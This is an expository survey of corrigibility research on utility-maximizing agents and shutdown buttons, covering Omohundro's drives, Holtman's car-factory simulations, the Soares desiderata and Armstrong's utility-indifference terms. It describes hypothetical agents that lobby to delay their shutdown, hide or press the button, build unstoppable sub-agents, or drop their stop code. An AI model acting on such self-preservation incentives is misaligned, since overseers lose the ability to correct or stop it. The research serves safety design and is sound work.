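# Making a utility-maximizing agent corrigible by transforming its utility function

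## Utility-maximizing agents and why they resist a shutdown button

An artificial agent is corrigible if it does not resist when authorized people switch it off or change its goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term in *Corrigibility* (2015). Programmers who expect to have made mistakes in an agent's goal can keep a shutdown button in reserve, but an agent that pursues its goal competently will usually have a reason to keep people away from the button. One line of research tries to remove that reason with a general method for altering whatever goal the programmers started from.

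The agents discussed here are utility maximizers, an idealization from economics and decision theory. A toy car factory from Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) can illustrate the terms that describe them.

- A state is everything about the world at one time step, such as how many cars the factory has built and whether anyone has pressed the button.
- An action is an option open to the agent in that state, such as building ten petrol cars.
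- A reward is the number that the agent's goal assigns to one step. Ten petrol cars at 2 each make a reward of 20.
- The discount factor γ shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 20 counts as 18 if it arrives one step from now.
- Utility is the discounted sum of all the rewards, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An even chance of 20 or 10 has an expected utility of 15.
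- The value function V gives the highest expected utility that the agent can reach from a given state. With 25 steps of petrol cars ahead and no button, the factory's starting value is about 186.

In symbols, for a state x,

$$V(x)=\max_{a}\sum_{y}p(x,a,y)\,\bigl(R(x,y)+\gamma V(y)\bigr)$$

where p(x, a, y) is the probability that action a turns state x into state y, and R(x, y) is the reward for that step. The agent takes whichever action reaches the maximum. Because V(y) on the right-hand side is the value of the next state, each choice takes the whole future into account, including the part that comes after somebody presses a button.

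### The incentive to resist correction

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that nearly all sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems would protect themselves and their utility functions unless designers explicitly counteract the tendency. His standard example is a robot whose utility function rewards winning chess games. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so that outcome has very low utility. If an action makes unplugging less likely and loses fewer wins than it saves, taking it has higher expected utility, so a maximizer takes it. The argument assumes only that the agent can serve its goal better while running, and doesn't require a survival instinct or hostility.

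A change of goal looks just as bad to the agent, for the same reason. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagines someone trying to add checkers to the chess robot's utility function. The robot would then play less chess, so it rates the change poorly by its current utility function, which counts only chess. Understanding what its makers wanted doesn't alter an agent's judgment. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes U and learns that its programmers had meant to give it a different function, U*. The agent still evaluates the switch to U* by U, and the switch scores poorly. A better grasp of the programmers' intentions may simply make the agent better at hiding the mismatch.

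Nearly all utility-maximizing agents would resist changes to their utility functions. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) lists three exceptions: a utility function that refers to its own stored copy, a function so large that deleting unused parts saves resources, and a conflict in which the agent can deter an opponent by visibly adopting a taste for retaliation. He considers the first two unlikely. An agent may also accept a new goal when the alternative is destruction. None of these exceptions gives programmers a general way to correct an agent.

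The argument also assumes that capable systems behave like maximizers. Omohundro's reason for expecting this is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can waste resources. For example, if it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will spend fuel travelling in circles. A system able to redesign itself would have reason to remove such weaknesses. This reasoning concerns where self-improvement leads, so we can infer little from it about any particular machine that is still improving.

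The argument also doesn't establish how strong the incentive to resist shutdown is. A self-driving car can have an off switch that its actuators cannot reach, so it cannot act on the incentive. According to Holtman, the difficulty arises with agents that can create or take control of new actuators, which he thinks any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection can do. Such an agent could disable the shutdown code, talk the programmers out of pressing the button, or build a second agent that has no button.

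Soares and colleagues think it is generally unsatisfactory to list these behaviours and subtract utility for each. An agent that maximizes U still gains if its programmers go on believing that U is what they intended. A penalty for deception does not remove that incentive, so the agent's best plan becomes whatever way of shaping the programmers' beliefs falls outside the written definition of deception. The programmers have then built a machine that searches for gaps in their list, and Soares and colleagues object to the search even where everyone expects it to fail. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

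Omohundro makes a similar point about barriers to self-modification. A system forbidden to rewrite its own code may build a proxy agent to run the forbidden computation, or add an interpreted layer on top of the code and modify that layer. Penalties can discourage known tricks, but designers can't penalize a trick nobody has thought of, and an agent more capable than its designers is the most likely to find one.

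### The car factory

Holtman's factory turns the incentive into numbers. An agent runs the assembly line for 25 time steps and can build either ten petrol cars or ten electric cars in each. People like petrol cars at first because they are cheaper, then discover their disadvantages, and after some deliberation press a button that means "stop petrol car production". If the agent leaves them alone, they press it at the end of step 6. The baseline reward function R_N applies before the press and R_S after it:

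| | Petrol car | Electric car |
|---|---|---|
| R_N, before the press | 2 | 1 |
| R_S, after the press | −2 | 1 |

Holtman suggests interpreting the button press as a new law against selling petrol cars, and the rewards as profit margins. The factory keeps running after the press, but the example has the same structure as the shutdown problem, with one goal before the press and another after it.

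The agent can also lobby by building nine petrol cars instead of ten in any time step and using the spare capacity to move the button press earlier or later. A parameter called lobbying power sets how many time steps each lobbying action shifts the press. It represents a combination of the agent's intelligence, the gaps in any rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions resist it. The simulated agent does not learn. It predicts perfectly because the simulator lets it consult a copy of the toy world's physics, so its behaviour reflects the reward function rather than incomplete training.

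Holtman records each run as a string of symbols. `p` is a step in which the agent makes petrol cars, `>` is a step in which it lobbies for a later button press, `<` is a step in which it lobbies for an earlier one, and `#` marks the press. With no lobbying power, the run begins `pppppp#`, and the agent then makes electric cars until the end. With lobbying power 0.2, the run begins `ppppp>p#`. Lobbying delays the press by only a fifth of a step, but time moves in whole steps, so the press comes at the end of step 7. The agent gives up one car, worth 2, at step 6 and earns 20 instead of 10 at step 7, a gain of 10, or 9 after one step's discount.

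At lobbying power 0.3 the trace is `ppp>>>>p#`. Four lobbying actions now add two steps of petrol production. The agent takes them as late as they can still work, since discounting gives later losses less weight. At 0.6 the press moves to step 14. At 1.0 each action delays the press by a full step, and the agent lobbies from step 6 almost to the end of the factory's life, giving up nineteen cars so that the press comes too late to matter. At 5.0 one lobbying action every five steps keeps the button unpressed throughout.

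If the button is pressed with time left, the agent obeys and switches to electric cars at once, so it would pass a test that pressed the button and watched the response. The problem is its behavior before the press, which the difference in utility explains. A press after step 6 leaves the agent with a total utility of about 140, compared with the 186 it could earn if the button were never pressed.

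### Balancing the rewards by hand

The agent lobbies because the button press lowers its income, so one remedy is to make up the loss. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press while holding lobbying power at 0.6.

| Electric car after the press | Reward per step after the press | When the press comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | end of step 14 |
| 1.5 | 15 | end of step 11 |
| 2.0 | 20 | end of step 6, with no lobbying |
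| 2.5 | 25 | end of step 5 |

At 2.0, the factory earns 20 per step both before and after the button press. Changing the time of the press gains nothing and lobbying means giving up a car, so the agent does not lobby. At 1.5, each step of delay is worth 5, so the agent delays the press. At 2.5, an earlier press is better, so the agent lobbies to have its own button pressed sooner, and the trace begins `ppp<<#`. Seen from step 4, the two lobbying actions lose 3.8 and the extra step at the higher rate adds 4.05, a net gain of only 0.25.

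Small errors do not show in the agent's behavior because it must give up a car to lobby. At 1.9, the agent would still prefer a later press, but delaying the press by one step would gain it only 1, which is less than the value of the car. The agent would act on this preference if lobbying required a small enough sacrifice.

Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an agent that acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. Suppose the ordinary first action leads to a utility of 100 if nobody presses the button and c if somebody does, and the chance of a press is 50%. Its expected utility is then 50 + 0.5c. A manipulative action that lowers the utility without a press to 99 but cuts the chance of a press to 10% has an expected utility of 0.9 × 99 + 0.1c, so the agent prefers it whenever c is below 97.75. If the action instead raises the chance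 of a press to 90%, the agent prefers it whenever c is above 100.25. Soares and colleagues show that for any manipulation of either kind, the agent will prefer to manipulate if c is low enough or high enough, respectively. The less utility the agent loses by manipulating, the more the range of c in which it prefers the ordinary action narrows toward 100.

The same reasoning applies to any gamble, and *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates it with casino bets. A gambler with an even chance of winning 100 dollars or 10 dollars expects 55. She should accept a cut in the top prize to 90 dollars if it raises her chance of winning that prize to 75%, because she then expects 70. If both outcomes pay 100 dollars, she gains nothing by changing the odds. Similarly, an agent has no incentive to change the probability that its shutdown button is pressed if it expects the same utility either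 way.

Programmers could write the balancing number into the reward function, but they would have to do so before starting the agent. In the factory example, the number is 2.0 because petrol cars earn 2 and the factory makes both kinds of car at the same rate. With a less simple goal, programmers would have to forecast how much the agent could have earned if nobody had pressed the button, without knowing when the press would come or in what circumstances.

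Letting people choose the balancing amount when they press the button does not help either, because the agent gains from a larger amount and so has another reason to lobby them. Holtman credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the solution, which is to have the agent compute the amount itself when the button is pressed.

### The safety layer

Such a computation can be the same for every goal, so a general remedy is conceivable. A safety layer takes a baseline utility function U_N and returns a modified one, U, which the agent maximizes. People supply the shutdown utility function U_S separately. Holtman's version uses R_N before the button press and R_S after it, and adds a correction term at the press. The lobbying agent in the factory is the special case where this term is zero.

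The layer has to evaluate the baseline utility function without relying on knowledge of its contents. A hand-tuned reward has to be retuned for each goal, and a list of penalties only covers the tricks somebody foresaw. A layer that works as intended would treat a chess goal and a car goal alike. In comments on *New paper*, the post that announced his work, Holtman said an important point of the design is that the baseline may be very complex and opaque. Hudson presents a different construction in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) and claims that it also applies to any goal.

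*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which deals with agents that learn what people value, gives an engineering reason for this separation. It argues that a shutdown mechanism should not depend on the rest of the system being free of critical errors. People press the button when they think something else has gone wrong. The paper therefore recommends a small, simple module whose code people could rigorously verify, and an agent with no incentive to remove it.

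A safety layer leaves the baseline goal as it is, including any flaws. Soares and colleagues treat the baseline, U_N, as a first attempt that may be flawed and should not be trusted. Until the button is pressed, the agent does whatever the baseline ranks highest. Holtman gives the example of an agent that starts a hobby club where people build petrol engines for fun, because the engines will go into petrol cars. This influences people, perhaps harmlessly, and the layer does nothing to prevent it. The layer should ensure that the agent does not resist if people come to dislike the results and try to press the button.

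Designers must also specify U_S, and Soares and colleagues concede that defining safe shutdown behaviour is itself a hard problem. The button also doesn't help if people discover a mistake too late. Holtman notes that discovering a loophole in the baseline "might not always be a survivable event", and he asks for the safest possible baseline underneath the layer.

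## The properties a corrigible construction must have

Before anyone can say whether a safety layer works, they need a list of what it must do. Soares and colleagues wrote one that later authors still amend and argue over. It has five desiderata for the modified utility function U, given a baseline U_N and a shutdown utility function U_S:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down once somebody has pressed the button.
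2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself, or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. U gives the agent an incentive to build sub-agents and successor agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

All five concern what U rewards. An agent that would gain by blocking the button but cannot reach it therefore still fails desideratum 2.

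### Five agents that each fail one test

Each desideratum rules out an agent that the other four would allow. The car factory can illustrate this, as long as the agent's meddling doesn't reduce car production. Holtman's lobbying agent gave up cars to delay the button press, which a pure maximizer of U_N would never do, so it failed desideratum 5 as well as desideratum 2.

**Ignoring the button.** Suppose U still rewards petrol cars at the old rate after people press the button. The agent then lets them press it, because a press doesn't lower its utility, but it keeps making petrol cars afterwards.

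**Hiding the button.** If pressing the button lowers the agent's utility, the agent has an incentive to block access to it. It has to park finished cars somewhere, so it parks them against the button, which doesn't reduce production. If somebody climbs over the cars and presses the button anyway, the agent still switches to making electric cars at once.

**Pressing the button itself.** If the reward after the press is too high and the agent has a spare robot arm, it presses the button at the first opportunity and then obeys, so people never get the petrol cars they wanted. An agent without an arm could be worse. Soares and colleagues point out that if the reward for shutdown is high enough, an agent that can't press its own button may deliberately cause harm to convince the programmers to press it.

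**Building a sub-agent that won't stop.** Holtman lets the factory agent add a second assembly line for petrol cars, run by a sub-agent. The agent can choose between two kinds of sub-agent at the same price: one that halts when the main agent sends it a stop signal, and one that keeps building petrol cars whatever happens. If it picks the unstoppable one, it can obey its own button perfectly while the second line keeps producing petrol cars.

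An agent that stays switched off from the first step obeys every command, leaves the button alone and builds no sub-agents. Only desideratum 5 excludes such an agent, so the problem would be trivial without that requirement.

Desiderata 4 and 5 also conflict. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the control software for its heavy machinery. Making the machines halt safely on command takes time and computing power that would produce more U_N if the agent used them for construction. Desideratum 4 requires the extra work, while a literal reading of desideratum 5 forbids it. Telling the agent to put preserving its shutdown behavior above everything else would not help, because it might then use a great deal of its resources verifying and reverifying that it could shut down. Soares and colleagues leave open how much U_N an agent should be willing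 to give up to preserve its shutdown behavior.

### What the five leave out

The same paper also describes corrigibility more broadly. A corrigible agent in this wider sense does at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
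- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new systems or modifies itself.

The five desiderata cover much less. They require the agent to tolerate a shutdown but not to help with one, and they don't cover other kinds of correction. They restrict deception only when the agent uses it to influence the button. A factory agent could meet all five and still lie to customers about exhaust fumes to sell more cars. It could also notice that the wire to the button had corroded and not report it, since the desiderata only rule out an incentive to prevent a press.

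Soares and colleagues deliberately narrowed the problem to shutdown, which they call a brute form of correction. They use the button as a small formal model and don't expect anyone to attach one to a real agent. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, also focus on a single yes-or-no shutdown instruction, reasoning that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it is off. But they add criteria about keeping people informed and making shutdown harmless.

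Holtman found a gap even within this narrower problem. In one of his simulations, something in the factory's surroundings will disable electric car production at step 10. The agent can prevent this at step 3 by making one fewer car, but it doesn't if its only safeguard is Holtman's correction term. After the usual button press at step 6, it makes electric cars for three steps and then stands idle for the rest of the run, because it could now make only petrol cars, at a loss. The button is meant to switch the agent to making electric cars, and although the agent obeys, it can no longer make them.

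Holtman therefore adds a sixth desideratum: U must give the agent an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators that it will need for shutdown to be at least minimally successful. (An actuator is anything the agent can use to act on the world, such as a robot arm or an assembly line.) This restores a little of the broader demand for repairing safety measures. To meet it, he adds a penalty g to the baseline reward, which gives a slightly extended baseline:

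$$R'_N = R_N + g$$

### Two desiderata as equations

"Incentivize" is a loose word for a proof to rest on. Holtman replaces it, for desiderata 1 and 5, with a comparison between agents. He stores the agent's reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or anything else might alter it, and writes Rx for a world that has R in the agent's memory and is otherwise in state x. The symbol π*_p(Rx) stands for the action that a maximizer of R takes there. For every x, he requires:

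$$\text{button just pressed in }x\;\Rightarrow\;\pi^*_p(R\,x)=\pi^*_p(R_S\,x)$$

$$\text{button pressed earlier in }x\;\Rightarrow\;\pi^*_p(R\,x)=\pi^*_p(R_S\,x)$$

$$\text{button not pressed in }x\;\Rightarrow\;\pi^*_p(R\,x)=\pi^*_p(R'_N\,x)$$

The first two lines are desideratum 1. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent must do exactly what an agent built from the start to maximize R_S would do in the same situation. Holtman needs two lines because his design applies the correction term only in the step right after the press, so the formula for R differs between that step and later ones. The last line is desideratum 5. Until the press, the agent must act exactly like a maximizer of the extended baseline.

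These equations compare actions, and two identical maximizers could pick different but equally good actions. The equality would then fail only because of the tie. The subscript p marks a version of the agent that breaks ties by a fixed rule. Among equally good actions, it first prefers those that leave its stored reward function unchanged, then breaks any remaining ties by a set order.

The equations are stricter than the original wording in one way, since they require the same action in every state. They also place no condition on how the agent reached a state. The idle factory satisfies the second line, because an R_S maximizer that started without a working electric car line would stand idle too. The third line allowed the damage, because a maximizer of petrol car income has no reason to protect equipment for electric cars. The penalty g is meant to give the agent a reason to protect it.

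### Why preventing and causing a press are harder to formalize

Holtman gives no matching equations for desiderata 2 and 3. To write them, he would need a way to identify the actions that count as preventing or causing a press, and his model has none. In his model, a command to a robot arm and a message to a voter are both actions that change the probabilities of later states, and almost anything a busy agent does will slightly change the probability of a press.

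Soares and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They warn that an action can fit the description used in their theorems, giving up some U_N to make a press less likely, without being manipulative. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a new sub-agent corrigible, which might reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the button. A rule against lowering the probability of a press would forbid this conduct, which desideratum 4 requires. Some manipulative actions, meanwhile, don't fit the description.

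The equation for desideratum 5 does part of the work. A maximizer of the baseline earns the same rewards whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up a single car to move the press, and an agent that acts just like it won't either. But the agent also inherits any reason that the baseline itself contains for touching the button. Holtman tested this by letting the agent press or disable the button at step 3, with a side effect on that step's car production:

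- When either action cut production by 1%, the agent left the button alone.
- When production stayed the same, pressing, disabling and leaving the button were equally good.
- When production rose by 1%, the agent either pressed the button or disabled it.

A maximizer of the baseline has no reason to park its cars anywhere other than against the button, so an agent that parks them there can satisfy every equation above.

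Holtman's answer is partly that designers should build the agent and the button so that pressing or disabling the button would use up substantial resources, which the agent would rather spend on cars. He also assumes that the baseline contains no explicit incentive related to the button. Given both, he expects desiderata 2 and 3 to hold with high likelihood. This claim is weaker than his claim for desiderata 1 and 5, which he proves under stated conditions on the agent and its world. The assumption about the baseline also fits poorly with the aim of a layer that works on any baseline, since somebody has to check that a complex and opaque goal never happens to reward tampering with the button. Holtman also notes that an agent can provably satisfy all six desiderata and still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

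### Whether an agent may cause its own shutdown

Not everyone accepts desideratum 3, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley kept it when he restated the shutdown problem in 2024. He asks for agents that shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, that don't try to prevent or cause the press, and that otherwise pursue goals competently. He thinks that people should control the button, and that an agent interferes with that control if it makes a press either less or more likely. He also thinks that agents that seek shutdown are unlikely to be very useful.

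Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown because he does not assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. His agents must shut down when asked to in specified circumstances C, must not try to prevent such requests in C, and must otherwise pursue goals competently. He refers to requests because people can ask for shutdown without using a button, and he limits the requirement to C because different circumstances may call for different shutdown behavior.

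Thorstad's purpose explains much of the difference. He is examining arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An obvious objection is that people could switch off a malfunctioning system. To assess this objection, he only needs to know how agents would behave when their actions would lead to such a catastrophe, so he takes C to be those circumstances. An agent that resists shutdown during harmless work can still pass this version of the test.

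Thorstad has a good point about warnings. Suppose an agent discovers that its own work is about to poison a reservoir and urges its operators to switch it off. Thornley's wording seems to forbid this. The broader description of corrigibility favors the warning, since an agent that reports a broken safety measure may well cause its operators to press the shutdown button. But dropping the ban would again allow an agent to do harm in order to get the button pressed, and only the general demand for competence would count against this. A narrower ban could allow honest warnings and forbid provocation, but it would require defining an honest warning, which is open to the same objection as a penalty for deception.

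The restriction to C is harder to build into a safety layer. A utility function that required obedience only in catastrophic circumstances would need a reliable way to detect them, and people often press the button before they know how serious the problem is.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a position in between. Its agent must never block a shutdown that the human has requested, and must never cause one that the human hasn't requested, even to avert a disaster. The agent could carry out a requested shutdown itself.

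Goldstein and Robinson go much further in *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), proposing agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers get useful work from such an agent by placing barriers between it and shutdown and removing them once it has completed its tasks. Because the goal is easy to reach, the agent should not need dangerous sub-goals. Goldstein and Robinson also argue that they can overcome the worry that it would manipulate people into shutting it down. Even if they can, their proposal replaces the baseline goal, so it gives up desiderata 3 and 5 and cannot serve as a safety layer in the sense used here.

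An agent made indifferent by a correction term would not urge its operators to shut it down in the reservoir case either, unless its baseline gave it a separate reason to.

In the table, "utility function" marks criteria about what U rewards, "behavior" marks criteria about what the agent does, and "environment" marks those that also depend on the world around it.

| Criterion | What it forbids | What it constrains |
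|---|---|---|
| 1. Obey a press | Pursuing the baseline after the press | Utility function; behavior when written as an equation |
| 2. Do not prevent a press | An incentive to hide, disable or delay the button | Utility function; also the environment, because tampering must be costly |
| 3. Do not cause a press | An incentive to press the button or provoke others into pressing it | Utility function; also the environment, for the same reason |
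| 4. Build only agents that obey | An incentive to create sub-agents or successors that ignore shutdown commands | Utility function |
| 5. Otherwise maximize the baseline | Idling, or departing from the baseline before the press | Utility function; behavior when written as an equation |
| 6. Maintain the means of shutdown | Letting necessary sensors and actuators fail | Utility function; also the environment, which must not be too hostile |
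| Broader corrigibility | Deceiving programmers, or leaving broken safety measures unrepaired and unreported | Behavior |
| Thornley's shutdown problem | Ignoring, preventing or causing a press; incompetence otherwise | Behavior |
| Shutdown problem limited to circumstances C | Ignoring or preventing shutdown requests in C; incompetence otherwise | Behavior |

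## The first correction terms and how they failed

Stuart Armstrong was the first to propose a safety layer, in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines people who don't fully understand an AI's motives, so one of them keeps a finger on a detonator. This precaution does little by itself, because the AI only has to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it defects. If being blown up had the same utility for the AI as successfully defecting, it would have no reason to take control of them first. But people can't work out the utility of defecting when the AI's goal is too complicated for them to understand, so Armstrong proposes a rule that calculates the necessary adjustment from the utility function itself.

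### Armstrong's utility indifference

Let X be an event with two possible results. If X = 1 the explosives go off, and if X = 0 they don't. Armstrong turns a utility function u into an indifferent one, v, in three steps:

1. Sort the possible worlds in which X takes place into groups that share the same history up to X. Call one such group E.
2. Divide each group into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0. Calculate the average utility of each part, U(E₁) and U(E₀), weighted by probability.
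3. Leave the utility of every world in E₀ as it was. For every world ω in E₁, subtract the average of E₁ and add the average of E₀:

$$v(\omega)=u(\omega)-U(E_1)+U(E_0)$$

The average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which is U(E₀). Both parts of the group now have the same average utility, so the agent gains nothing by making X = 1 more or less likely. The rule shifts the utility of every world in E₁ by the same amount, so the agent ranks those worlds in the same order as before.

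For example, suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it continues working and 4 if it shuts down. People will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5, and the agent can block it, which lowers its utility by 1. Without a correction, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and blocking it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent blocks it. Armstrong's rule adds 10 − 4 = 6 to the shutdown outcome. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (4 + 6) = 10 and blocking it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

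The probability of a press no longer matters. Leaving the button alone is worth 10 whether that probability is 0.5 or 0.9. An unreliable way of blocking the button wouldn't help the agent either. The attempt lowers the value of continuing to 9, so the rule sets the value of a shutdown to 9 as well.

Armstrong recommends something like a quantum measurement for X. A designer could have the button start a measurement that sets off the explosives in nearly every case. The agent would then value an explosion as highly as the rare outcome in which the explosives fail. Armstrong chooses this kind of event because its probability stays constant and the agent can never become certain of the result. If the agent knew that X = 0 was impossible, the rule would have to average over an empty set of worlds, dividing zero by zero. An ordinary button lacks both protections, because people press it for reasons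 that the agent can influence and sometimes predict with certainty.

Armstrong also considers an agent that rewrites its own utility function. He expects the agent to choose another indifferent function unless being indifferent puts it at a disadvantage, for example because another agent has sworn to blow up indifferent AIs. But he warns that this isn't guaranteed.

### Three aims of indifference

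Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, distinguish three things designers might want from such methods. Their running example is a robot at a concert venue. It decides at the door who gets a wristband marked "18 and over", and later it serves drinks at the bar. It earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 for asking a customer for ID. Humans spot-check 1% of its wristband decisions, and it loses 1 if they find that it made the wrong one. The robot would expect about 0.50 per customer if it gave wristbands only to people who look old enough, but it expects 0.99 if it gives one to everyone, so it does that.

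**Event-dependent rewards.** The reward for serving a drink should depend on the wristband without giving the robot a reason to hand out more wristbands. One solution is to base the reward on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID, which the robot can't change. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this method doesn't suit cases where people want to use the event to control the agent in the actual world, as they do with a shutdown button. For those cases they suggest tying the reward to rare events outside the agent's control. The robot would then gain reward for serving an adult and lose reward for serving a minor, but only when a human has checked the customer's ID.

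**Effective disbelief.** Designers may want an agent to act as if some event Z could never happen. They can achieve this by giving it a constant reward c whenever Z happens, whatever it did. Its expected reward is then

$$c\,P(Z)+\bigl(1-P(Z)\bigr)\,E[R\mid\text{not }Z]$$

If the agent can't affect the probability of Z, it can only improve the expected reward given that Z doesn't happen. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent that thinks Z is impossible. The proof fails if the agent can affect P(Z).

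**Seamless transition.** The agent should maximize one reward function, R, until a certain time and another, R′, afterwards, without preparing for the change. At the transition it receives a corrective reward equal to the most it could still have earned from R minus what it expects to earn from R′. If the robot switches from the door reward to the bar reward with this correction, it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. It gives wristbands to people who look old enough and then serves anyone wearing one.

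A shutdown button combines the first aim with the third. The agent's goal has to depend on whether somebody presses the button, and the agent shouldn't prepare for that change. The corrective reward above assumes a transition time fixed in advance, but people can press a button at any time.

### The 2015 correction term

Soares and colleagues adapted Armstrong's idea to their model of an agent that acts once before it learns about a press (a₁) and once afterwards (a₂). They argue that the correction has to keep up with the agent's circumstances. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has more to lose from a shutdown, while one that suffers a loss may prefer to be shut down. They therefore make the correction term f depend on the first action:

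$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2)&\text{if the observation }o\text{ shows no press}\\U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1)&\text{if }o\text{ shows a press}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-E[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1]$$

The first part of f is a bonus equal to what the agent would expect to get from the baseline if nobody pressed the button. The second part is a penalty that cancels what it expects to get from shutting down.

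The definition isn't circular, even though f is defined in terms of what the agent will do after a press, and the agent chooses that second action using U, which contains f. The value of f is the same for every possible second action, so it doesn't change which of them is best. After a press the agent therefore maximizes U_S, which satisfies desideratum 1.

The effect on the first action follows from the two cases. If somebody presses the button, the expected value of U is

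$$E[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1]+f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]$$

If nobody presses it, the expected value is also E[U_N | no press; a₁], by definition. An average of two equal numbers is the same whatever their weights, so

$$E[U;a_1]=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]$$

The probability of a press no longer affects the agent's choice. In the earlier example, the agent could accept 99 instead of 100 to cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. With the correction, it compares 99 with 100 and refuses. It won't give up any U_N to change the chance of a press.

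### Betting with the button

The formula makes the agent choose its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss worth 10 in baseline utility if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected baseline utility given no press is then 10, so the agent builds the arm.

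The agent behaves as if committing to press the button after tails prevented tails, but the arm has no effect on the coin, which still lands tails half the time. When it lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent collects the bonus, which is now 10 because the agent wins in every world where the button isn't pressed.

Holtman added the same incentive to the car factory simulation. At step 3 the agent can either build its usual ten petrol cars or take a gamble that makes twenty if it wins and none if it loses. A loss also triggers an arm that presses the button. At a 30% chance of winning, the gamble produces six cars on average, which is worse than a certain ten. The agent with the 2015 correction term still takes it, because a loss always triggers a press and the agent therefore leaves losses out of its calculation. It gambled at every probability in the simulation, from 30% to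 70%. The uncorrected agent gambled only at 70%, since an early press would reduce its future income from petrol cars.

The simulation had no penalty for using the arm. Adding one would discourage some bets, but the agent values even a one-in-a-million chance of a large prize as highly as a certain one if it can arrange for the button to be pressed in all the other cases. It would therefore accept a large penalty to use an arm that does this.

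Soares and colleagues describe worse versions. An agent that can't reach its button might again do harm to provoke a press, but now whenever it gets bad news. The agent can also have an incentive to prevent a press, because a press that follows good news removes that news from the calculation. If the programmers tend to shut the agent down when things go especially well by its flawed baseline, it has a reason to change the programmers. The agent therefore violates desideratum 3 in the first case and desideratum 2 in the second, even though it won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press as such.

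The result on effective disbelief explains the gap. An agent can safely act as if a press were impossible only when it can't influence whether a press happens, and building an arm gives it that influence.

Fixing the weights of the two goals doesn't solve the problem either. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Utility indifference* considers an agent that always gives 75% of the weight to its normal goal, assuming the button isn't pressed, and 25% to its shutdown goal, assuming it is. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if the asteroid hits and not otherwise. If the button isn't pressed, the asteroid must have missed, so the agent acts as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%. It could "improve" its odds of winning a lottery in the same way.

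### No reason to preserve shutdown behavior

The second negative result concerns desideratum 4. The agent chooses its first action based only on baseline utility without a press, so it ignores how that action would affect a later shutdown. With the numbers from the first example, suppose the agent on the construction project can save 0.01 of baseline utility by leaving out the code that makes its machines stop on command. If the machines can't stop, a shutdown is worth −1,000 by U_S instead of 4, and the correction rises from 6 to 1,010.01. A press then leaves the agent with 10.01, compared with 10 if the stop code works, so the agent leaves out the code.

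Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the saving and however great the harm to a later shutdown. The penalty part of f causes this, because it compensates the agent for any damage it does to U_S. Arbital credits an objection of this kind to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein and draws the general lesson that nobody should put a minus sign in front of a utility function. By the same reasoning, an agent that can modify its own code has no incentive to keep its shutdown function. An agent that didn't account for the changing correction would instead disapprove of later versions of itself that calculated a different value.

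This is the conflict between desiderata 4 and 5 again, since a true baseline maximizer would also save the 0.01. Soares and colleagues think the gambling problem may be fixable but that this one is harder. They say a then-unpublished version of Armstrong's method avoids it, although agents using that version still take bad gambles.

The corrective reward for seamless transitions has a similar weakness. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could delete it without gaining or losing any expected reward, and they suggest leaving a small fraction ε of the new reward uncancelled. With ε = 0.001 in the construction example, a press would be worth 10 + 0.004 with the stop code and 10.01 − 1 without it, so the agent would keep the code. But a press would then be worth slightly more to the agent than no press, which brings back a weak incentive to cause one. A larger ε would strengthen that incentive.

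*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* tests a simpler form of indifference, in which the agent's reward for shutting down equals whatever it would expect to receive once it has reached the button. The agent may still have an incentive to avoid reaching the button, or to become an agent without one. In the paper's example, the agent accepts shutdown because avoiding the button carries a slight penalty.

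Holtman attributes part of the 2015 result to the model. In that model, the agent's utility function sits outside the simulated world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent never has a reason to spend resources protecting it.

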